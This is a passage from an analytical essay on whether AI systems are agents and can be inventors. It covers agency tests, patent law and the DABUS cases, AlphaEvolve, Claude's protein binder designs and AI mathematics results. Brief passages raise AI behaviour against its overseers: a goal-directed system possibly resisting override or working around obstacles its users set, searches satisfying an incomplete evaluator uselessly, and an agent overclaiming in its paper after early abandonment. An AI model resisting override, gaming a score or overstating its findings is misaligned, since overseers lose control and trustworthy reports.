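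Suppose a company gives the same model a faulty program, permission to run commands, a file for notes, and instructions to work until the program runs correctly. If a command that used to install a component now produces an error, the model can read the error and try another way without being retrained. The combined system passes the test for any change whose effects it can observe, provided it does try something else. A system that repeated the failed command twenty times would behave like the thermostat.

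*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the formal version of the test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism variables", such as how slippery the ice is, but they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent if the modeller includes mechanism variables, but not if the modeller omits them. The paper adds that the method is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller chooses, and that their algorithm wrongly merges a human and a robot into one agent if they have the same goal.

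These problems are serious for an algorithm meant to find agents automatically, but less serious for the definition. An engineer can still change what a command does and watch how a system responds, even if there is no neutral way to decide which changes to try.

The test also explains why agency bears on control. *Discovering Agents* includes the example of a machine whose decisions a person can override. A system that chooses actions by their effects will generally do better if it takes the chance of being overridden into account, because an override changes what its actions lead to. Such a system won't necessarily resist being overridden, but it might, whereas a thermostat never does anything to stop a person from switching it off.

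### Degrees of agency

A yes-or-no test leaves out how much of an agent something is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions.

Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 2 a person must be ready to take over at any moment, and at level 5 the system needs no oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system scores 3 if it has minor effects in the physical world, or substantial effects that work only through people. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal, to breaking goals into parts and balancing them against each other, to generating its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do.

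| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are old by the standards of 2026, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that the systems can't be ranked in a single order. The car is more autonomous than Claude but much less general. AlphaGo needs less supervision than ChatGPT-3.5, but it can affect only a game of Go. Calling one system "more of an agent" than another therefore means little without naming the dimension.

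Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, which they define as the ability to break a complex goal into subgoals, but say it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. They suggest that researchers could measure goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system completes, compared with the time people need for the same tasks.

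Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still require an agent to pursue a goal and be able to interact with its environment. But they don't require human-like mental states, and they place having goals of one's own at the top of their scale of goal complexity. Barandiaran and colleagues require every agent to have goals of its own. Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems are agents is about this last requirement.

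### The trained model and the deployed system

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well. The numbers normally stay fixed while people use the model. By itself, the model only produces a likely continuation of the text it is given.

The "AI agents" that companies sell are systems that contain more than a language model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes one in which the language model selects actions towards a goal, while ordinary software manages those actions, tracks progress and communicates with tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the parts that safety assessors often need to examine together: the model, the controller that executes and checks its proposed actions, the memory, the tools, the credentials and the environment. A typical controller runs a loop in which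 the model assesses the situation, acts, observes the result and reassesses.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that describing an action is different from being able to perform it. A language model can write the command that deletes a company's customer database, but it can delete the database itself only if someone has connected it to software that runs its commands, with a password that permits deletion. Read-only access would prevent this, though the model could still do harm if a person, or a program with wider permissions, acted on what it wrote.

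It makes little sense to ask whether a model is an agent without saying how it is deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that tools, memory and added reasoning can each change a system's ratings even when the underlying model stays the same. Memory, for example, lets a system pursue goals that extend over time. Building an unchanged model into a service with hundreds of millions of users also raises its efficacy. They recommend reassessing a system for each deployment, and they leave open when a system has changed enough to be a different agent.

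The controller keeps the system going, but the model has to notice that a plan has failed and come up with a better one. Persistence alone does not make a system an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that people now hand over partly specified goals and expect a system to keep working until it succeeds, gets stuck, or reaches the limits of its authority. The paper does not count long-running work as agency in its stronger sense of the term, but such work provides a longer stretch of behaviour to judge.

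### Margaryan's case that AI is a tool

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thinks Harari is wrong to call AI an agent. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) describes three ways of thinking about AI: as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. She puts Harari among those who see a competitor. In her view, this takes agency away from people and gives it to machines. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that the agency really goes to whoever designs and controls the machines.

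She thinks calling AI a collaborator is no better, because real collaborators have a similar status, including a similar capacity for intentional action and moral responsibility, which current AI systems lack. She also cites the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined in 1960 that people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. But he admitted that people might end up involved more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

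Margaryan holds that AI is a tool, because an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and machines currently do none of this. She concludes that people should supply the purposes and keep AI firmly under their control. She thinks the choice of words matters because it influences how people design, regulate and use AI. She also warns that people can become too dependent on a tool.

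She reasonably worries that a company could avoid blame by saying that its software was an agent and had made its own decision. But agency in Kenton's sense doesn't transfer responsibility to the system. Employees are agents by any definition, and their employers often still have to answer for what they do at work. A company can likewise be fully responsible for a system that selects its own actions, and it has more reason to supervise such a system than to supervise a thermostat.

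Margaryan's list of features is partly about behaviour, and the evidence on that part is less favourable to her. A system that writes a plan, tests the result and revises the plan shows something like forethought and self-regulation, whatever is going on inside it. Intention and self-reflection are harder to judge, because if they require consciousness, watching a system may never settle whether it has them. But neither Kenton's definition nor the four dimensions require consciousness, and a system without it could still work around an obstacle its users had deliberately put there. Margaryan asserts that machines lack these features without examining any particular system, so her essay explains what she means by agency better than it shows what current systems can do.

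Whether people are in charge also depends on how AI is deployed. Someone who approves each command before it runs is using AI as a tool in Margaryan's sense. That is less true of someone who hands the same model a week's work and reads only the final report. Margaryan's advice that AI *should* remain a tool is needed only if AI could be something else. It may be good advice, and some researchers are trying to design AI that isn't an agent.

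### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, *Science*, 2025) raises a different objection. It argues that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered.

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to markets. A price condenses an enormous amount of detail about who makes a product and who wants it, so buyers can act without knowing that detail. Large models similarly condense what people have written and let users transform it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. People see an agent in the chatbot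 because they are used to learning from invented characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, which Farrell and colleagues describe as the chatbot's predecessors.

They argue that agents such as people and other animals can act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models in light of evidence and devise new goals, while large models can't. Large models, in their view, only sample from patterns in text and images, with no conception of what is true, and making them bigger won't change that. Farrell and Shalizi build on this work in *AI as Social Technology*, where they treat it as a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

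This account of where a model's abilities come from is persuasive. It also helps us think about responsibility, because it draws attention to the writers whose work a model depends on and to the companies that profit from it. But it is mostly about the trained model. A deployed language model can read an error message and try a different command, which a library catalogue connected to a controller could not do. In doing so, the model revises a plan in response to evidence, if only within one task. Farrell and colleagues do contrast large models with "more agentive systems" and see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities they list, though in early 2025 they thought that all such systems were very far from having them.

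Their comparison also rules out agency less firmly than they suggest. They class bureaucracies as social technologies and think it is a mistake to treat states as agents. But the first example of an agent in *Discovering Agents* is a firm, which also organizes many people's knowledge and work. The firm counts as an agent because it would change its price if its customers changed. Something can be both a social technology, because of where its information comes from, and an agent, because of how it behaves.

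If Arthur is right that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, then human inventors reorganize what they inherit, much as a model reorganizes what people have already written. In that case, dependence on earlier human work isn't enough to rule a system out as an inventor, whether or not it is an agent.

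## What counts as inventing, and who is the inventor

Human inventors build on earlier work too, so whether an AI system can be an inventor depends on which part of the work counts as inventing. There are usually four parts, though they overlap and repeat:

1. **Posing the problem:** someone decides what is needed and what would count as success.
2. **Producing candidates:** someone comes up with possible solutions.
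3. **Recognizing the good one:** someone sees which candidate solves the problem.
4. **Making it work:** someone builds it, tests it and fixes what goes wrong.

One person may do all of this, but suppose four people share it. Ana, a cyclist, wants a water bottle that she can drink from with one hand and that doesn't leak in her bag. Ben sketches forty caps. Chloe looks through the sketches and sees that one of them, a rubber disc with a slit, would open when Ana squeezed the bottle and close when she stopped. Dev makes the cap and tries different rubbers until one seals properly.

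Ana invented the cap if the decisive step is seeing the need, and Dev did if nothing is an invention until it works. Most people would probably choose Ben, because the cap was his idea. But if Ben drew slits and holes at random, without knowing what they would do, Chloe has the better claim, since she was the first to understand that the slit was a valve.

The same disagreement is possible if Ben is a computer program. If another program also does Chloe's job, the only people involved are the one who wanted a bottle and the one who made it.

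Real cases can be just as mixed. Halicin, a molecule that kills drug-resistant bacteria, began as a possible treatment for diabetes. According to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, MIT researchers set out to find an antibiotic in 2020, and a neural network picked out halicin. The network did Chloe's part of the work, on a molecule chemists already had, but the resulting patent rights list only human scientists.

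### Conception and reduction to practice

Lawyers have tested their definition of an inventor more thoroughly than anyone else, because a patent can be worth a lot of money. US law distinguishes conception from reduction to practice. Conception means forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". This wording comes from an 1890 legal treatise, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) repeats it in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The inventor needs a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiments.

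Reduction to practice means making the invention and showing that it works, or filing a patent application that describes it fully enough for others to make it. People who only carry out or test someone else's complete idea are not inventors. Much of the modern standard for inventorship comes from a 1994 case about treating HIV with the compound AZT. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had thought of the treatment, and government scientists then tested AZT against the virus. The Federal Circuit, the US court that hears patent appeals, held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the disputed inventions before the test results arrived.

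Under this test Ana is not the inventor of the bottle cap, because she had only a goal. Ben is the inventor if he understood what the slit would do. If he didn't, Chloe was the first person with an idea of a complete, working cap. Dev only reduced the idea to practice, unless finding the right rubber took extensive research, in which case nobody had a complete idea until he found it.

### The DABUS applications

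The physicist Stephen Thaler has spent years trying to get patent offices to accept a machine as an inventor. In 1994 he applied for a patent on a pair of neural networks and named himself as the inventor. According to R&D World's *Decades before OpenAI conceived of AI "innovators"*, Thaler disturbed one network so that it produced a stream of candidates, and trained the other to pick out the useful ones.

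In 2018 he applied for UK patents on two products he attributed to a later system, DABUS. One is a food container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges, so containers lock together and are easier to grip. The other is an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in a distinctive rhythm. The Artificial Inventor Project, the legal campaign behind the applications, has filed them in 18 jurisdictions.

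In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales records that Thaler conceded a person could sometimes be the inventor of what a machine produced, for example by writing a program to solve a particular problem, choosing its data skilfully, or spotting that its output was inventive. He said that nobody had done any of this, and that DABUS had only general training in the field, had no particular problem to solve, and identified the novelty of its own output.

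The USPTO refused the applications, reasoning that conception is a "mental act" and machines have no minds. The Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* in August 2022, but on the simpler ground that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. Inside Global Tech (2022) points out that the court did not decide whether an AI system can contribute to conception. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

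The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion that December. The Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and the court's summary of *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023) explains that this must be a natural person. Thaler had also argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The court answered that the rule about calves applies to physical property, and an invention is not physical property.

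Lord Kitchin asked at the hearing why Thaler did not simply name himself as the inventor. Thaler's counsel, Ryan Abbott, replied that this would be dishonest, according to Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown*. Kitchin later wrote in the judgment that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

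Thaler had two early successes, but neither counts for much. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that lists DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention is new. It doesn't check inventorship claims in international applications either, as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) notes. A week after the grant, a single judge of Australia's Federal Court held that an AI system could be an inventor. A larger panel of the same court reversed that decision, and the High Court of Australia declined to hear an appeal.

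Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new form in a related application, this time naming himself as the inventor, but attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. The High Court ruled against him in September 2025 because his papers still identified DABUS as the deviser. The judge had some sympathy for him as a victim of his own honesty. Other applicants can name a person as the inventor of something an AI system created, and nobody will question it.

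When Thaler asked for permission to appeal, he argued that an inventor is whoever causes a new thing to be made (Lambert, 2025, *The End of DABUS?*). That definition is too broad, because it would make Ana the inventor of a cap that she had paid Ben to think of. The High Court refused permission in November 2025, and the Court of Appeal later did too.

Most decisions since then have also gone against him. In February 2026 the European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusal of an application in which he named himself. In March the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case about whether a picture made by his AI system could be copyrighted. That month, The Artificial Inventor Project listed appeals still pending in Canada, China, South Korea, New Zealand and Brazil.

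### AI as an instrument

The USPTO's current guidance, issued on November 28, 2025, classes AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Under the guidance, AI systems may "provide services and generate ideas", but they remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. Examiners should reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, however sophisticated the system is.

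The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, based on three criteria courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. The USPTO now says these criteria apply only when more than one person is involved. When one person works with an AI system, there is no other possible joint inventor, so the only question is whether that person conceived the invention.

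On paper this seems stricter, because a significant contribution is less than a complete idea. But Rich and Borella (2025) argue that both versions rest on the same court decisions and that only the administration changed. They think the new leadership wants examiners to apply the old law more flexibly and grant more patents. The basic rule has not changed since. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, around September 2026) still describes the United States, the European Union and India as requiring a human inventor.

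### When a person states only a goal

Suppose a user types "design a food container that stacks securely and is easy to hold", an AI system returns a complete design with interlocking bumps, and the user adds nothing. Who conceived the container?

Before reading the answer, the user had only a general goal, which isn't enough. After reading it, the user may know every feature of the design and be able to describe it in detail, and the USPTO considers whether the person had that knowledge in its test. The USPTO also accepts that inventors may take ideas from others. So one could argue that the user conceived the container when they understood the answer.

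I think most readers of the guidance would find this argument strained, because conception is the formation of an idea, and the user received one already formed. If understanding were enough, Ana could become the inventor of the cap by studying Ben's sketch. The USPTO's rule for new plant varieties supports the same conclusion. To count as the inventor, a person who notices that a plant is unique and reproduces it must also have contributed to creating it. Breeders of hybrid corn would meet this condition, because they made the crosses as well as selecting the best one.

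If so, no person conceived the container, and because the AI system can't be its legal inventor, nobody can hold a valid US patent on it. But a user who had already thought of interlocking bumps, and asked the system only to calculate their size, would probably have conceived the design.

In practice, a user who claims to be the inventor will probably get past the examiner, because the USPTO presumes that applicants have named the right people. The risk comes later, if a competitor challenges the patent in court. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that investors should treat uncertainty about who invented something as a risk and include it in the price.

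German and Swiss courts require less. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that a person must be named as the inventor, but it accepted a form stating that Thaler had caused DABUS to generate the invention. heise's *BGH on Dabus* quotes the court as saying that the decisive factor is a human contribution that "significantly influenced the overall success". The court added that no existing system searches for inventions "without any human preparation or influence", according to Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection*. A Swiss court held in June 2025 that Thaler was an inventor because he had supplied data and training and had recognized the result as an invention.

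| Country | What the human inventor must have done | Could the user patent the container? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conceived the complete invention | Probably not validly |
| United Kingdom | Devised the invention | Unclear, because the High Court left open how much a person must contribute |
| Germany | Significantly influenced the overall result | Probably |
| Switzerland | Influenced how the system processed data | Perhaps, though Thaler had also trained his system |

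### Who may hold a right and what produced the idea

The container and its history would be the same in all four countries. The answers differ because the courts are deciding who may hold a legal right, not what produced the idea. A patent might not even need an inventor. In a 2021 dissent reported in ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*, Lord Justice Birss argued that if nobody could be identified as the inventor, the UK office simply had no name to put on the patent.

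The DABUS rulings are therefore not evidence against the second premise, that an AI system can invent by itself. The UK courts assumed that Thaler's account was true, and Kitchin noted that nobody had ever investigated it. *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (Lambert, 2023) explains that he wrote "technical advance" instead of "invention", and "generate" instead of "devise", to avoid prejudging the legal question. The American label "instrument" is not evidence against the premise either, because it would apply equally to a system that did everything without help. The South African patent also does not show that DABUS invented anything.

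Thaler's own papers contain a more useful test. He claimed that a person who had received the same training as DABUS and produced the same results would have qualified as the inventor. If the user had sent the one-line request for the container to an engineer, and the engineer had sent back the complete design, the engineer would be the inventor, not the customer. By that standard the AI system invented the container, whether or not the law recognizes it as the inventor.

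The test is harder to apply to DABUS, because it requires knowing what Thaler contributed. He told the UK office that the machine had recognized the novelty of its ideas, but the Swiss court relied on his having recognized the result himself. If he chose two good ideas from among many bad ones, he did what Chloe did.

### Does an inventor need purposes of its own?

One might still object that a system can't be an inventor unless it wants something, because an invention solves a problem, and problems exist only for those who have purposes. A slit in a rubber disc, for example, solves nothing until somebody wants to drink. On this view, an AI system produces arrangements of words or parts, and people turn some of them into inventions by having a use for them. Natural selection seems to support the objection. It produced the eye, which was new and works very well, but few people would call natural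 selection an inventor.

This shows that somebody must have a purpose, but it needn't be the inventor. Ben may have no interest in cycling and draw caps only because Ana pays him. His own purposes, such as earning a living, did not give him the idea of the slit. He needed to understand what would count as success, and he could get that understanding from Ana. An AI system can get it from a user's request or from a program that scores its answers.

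Natural selection is a harder example, but it also differs from inventing, because no plan of an eye existed before there were animals with eyes. An AI system can describe a container that nobody has made yet, and an engineer can check the description and build from it. Producing that description is much closer to having an idea, even if the system has no use for containers.

Producing a complete, new and workable idea is therefore enough for the second premise. Purposes matter mainly for the fourth premise, which is about control.

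## What AI systems have invented so far

By this standard, AI systems have already invented a few things. The best evidence comes from problems where researchers can test answers by computer or in a laboratory. When researchers gave AI agents open-ended questions with no such test, the results were much worse.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

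1. The system takes an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model suggests a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often starting with easy tests to weed out bad candidates cheaply.
4. The program goes into the database with its score. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

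Using a language model to evolve programs is a little like breeding hybrid corn, since both involve varying, testing and selecting. But genes recombine at random, while a language model draws on what programmers have written. Both the model and the selection matter. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small language model, or when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the best ones so far.

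AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1), AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

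Methods of this sort all have the same form. Each multiplication combines a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the first matrix with a weighted sum of the 16 entries of the second:

m_r = (u_r1·a_1 + … + u_r16·a_16) × (v_r1·b_1 + … + v_r16·b_16)

Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products. Finding a method with 48 multiplications means finding 48 sets of weights that give exactly the right answer for every pair of matrices.

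AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for the weights, rather than adjusting the weights directly. The researchers supplied a standard search program and an evaluator that checked how few multiplications each new version could achieve. They told the language model to aim for weights close to whole or half numbers, so that rounding would give an exact method. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to the search, a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers, and several other techniques. The penalty followed from the researchers' hint, but they had not listed the other changes as options. In topology optimization, by contrast, an engineer fixes the search procedure and the software only finds a shape.

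Nobody at DeepMind had the 48-multiplication method in mind before the search found it. The researchers wrote the evaluator, but they specified only what a good answer had to do, so writing it didn't amount to recognizing the method in advance. Ana gave the same kind of specification when she asked for a bottle cap that doesn't leak, and that didn't make her its inventor. A mathematician who returned the method in response to the same request would be its inventor. So AlphaEvolve invented it, and the second premise, taken literally, is true.

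It is a modest invention, though. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) doubts that it has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so on ordinary numbers AlphaEvolve's method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications. When a computer applies the method repeatedly to large matrices of width *n*, the work grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. Mathematicians already knew methods that achieve about n^2.37, although these are far too cumbersome to use. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that people had already found methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications, but not ones that can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

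The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it set records and advised on how to state them. Davis complains that DeepMind described only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record and did not disclose how many attempts or how much human work the results took.

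Google's use of AlphaEvolve in its own data centres is better evidence of practical value. A computer can run out of memory while it still has processor capacity to spare, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for choosing where to send each job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would use 20% of both scores −2.4, while one on which it would use 40% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory scores −4.75. The last two terms in the brackets add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job uses up both resources evenly.

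Engineers tested the rule in a simulator built from records of past workloads, then adopted it throughout Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

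Writing the evaluator can be very difficult. The user still typically provides it in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study of AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the score omits a requirement, the search may find an answer that satisfies the evaluator but is useless. AlphaEvolve can't work on problems where people have to test each candidate by hand.

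### Protein binders

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried a task involving protein binders, where the final test requires a laboratory. A binder is a protein that attaches to another specific protein, called the target. Many medicines work by attaching to something in the body, so finding a binder is often an early step towards a drug.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how people and Claude divided the work. People chose 16 targets, paid for the computing and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions. About a third of the instructions covered the science, including which design tools were available and how to rank candidates. The rest explained how to manage a project lasting one or two days, including how to pace spending and check the work of sub-agents. Anthropic revised this part over several trial runs until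 Claude could reliably keep going.

Two versions of Claude then did the following without human input into any design decision:

- They researched each target and chose where on its surface a binder should attach.
- They installed publicly available design programs and decided how much to use each one.
- They scored the candidates with other programs that predict how proteins fit together, and tried to improve the best ones.
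- They submitted a ranked list of 30 designs for each target.

Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. The laboratories did not know which model had produced each design or how highly the model had ranked it. One target clumped together during the tests, so its 120 designs gave no usable result. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked. Among the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% worked. Claude produced at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets and none for the other, a protein called MBP.

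In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15%. An open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1 allows a more direct comparison. Of its 245 designs, 9 worked, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. When a laboratory measured Claude's best binder alongside the winning entry, Claude's bound more than ten times as tightly.

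Anthropic was testing its own product, but it reported the failures and released the data, and the outside measurements make the main result fairly convincing. The choice of targets is a bigger limitation. According to Adaptyv, Anthropic picked them from Adaptyv's earlier competitions, hackathons and benchmark. Claude also had a library of reports on earlier designs. It was not simply copying published binder sequences, because it screened out designs that were too similar to them. Still, success on well-studied targets may not carry over to a protein that nobody has worked on.

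Claude also depended on specialized neural networks that other researchers had built. Ten generated the shapes of the proteins, and one program, SolubleMPNN, worked out the chemical sequence for 1,133 of the designs. These networks did much of what Ben did by sketching, and Claude did most of what Chloe did by picking out the good sketches, so crediting Claude alone would be misleading. But no person sketched or picked out a design, so the combined system has a good claim to be the inventor of the binders.

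Nobody knew whether a particular design would work until a laboratory tested it. The same was true of a cross between two lines of corn. A protein that attaches to its target is still a long way from being a medicine, which has to be safe and effective in people.

### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

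A laboratory test could show that the enzymes work as Anthropic says, but it can't settle the most important question, which is who first understood them. That depends on what the group shared. If the group's findings already contained the main idea, the group made the discovery, however much Claude added afterwards. If the group had only puzzling data and Claude was the first to explain it, Claude has a real claim to the discovery. It also matters whether the findings ever reached the model that did Anthropic's work.

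As in the AZT case, the question is who had the complete idea first. A court can consult dated notebooks, and the equivalent here would be the group's own records and the full transcript of what it told Claude. The group's account is good reason not to say that an AI system discovered the enzymes alone, and even Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped.

### Open problems in mathematics

It is easier to check where an idea came from if nobody had the answer beforehand. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built a test from problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. He required that a solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal.

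The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every logical step, so a computer can check it. The check doesn't catch mistakes in translating the problem into Lean, so a proof can pass and still prove the wrong statement. Volunteers and researchers on a Google project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18.

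In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI reported the first results for five models. Each model had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247.

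Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five, but these attempts cost over $220,000 in total. It found the counterexample again in all six attempts, but solved two of the other problems only once in three tries. So a single success or failure is a poor guide to what a model can do. Having to use Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

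On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release. Those 17 had all been open about two months earlier. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for OpenAI's model.

How much to trust each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts depends largely on whether it comes with a Lean proof. Many do, and other people can check these proofs on their own computers, provided that the formal statement matches the result the paper claims. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Mathematicians still need to read those, and reading hundreds of papers carefully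 could take years. The same model is behind OpenAI's claim in September to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that Willison (2026) describes as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

Outsiders also know little about how AI companies get such results. In August OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.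 Without that number, outsiders can't tell how reliable the model is, though failures on other problems don't affect whether a given proof is correct.

Most of these results are, strictly speaking, discoveries rather than inventions, but they are still relevant to the second premise. If a model can find an argument that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, it is hard to argue that AI systems can't form new ideas.

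### Open-ended AI research

A mathematical conjecture is precise, and a proof either works or doesn't. Most research starts from a vaguer question, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do this. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model has seen before.

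The original researchers wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in a program that let it use a computer and delegate work to sub-agents. For each question, it had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers then graded the papers as they would for the conference. They gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

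The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People had to fix one software bug, and after seeing the drafts they extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled those the original researchers had started with.

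The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on data tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

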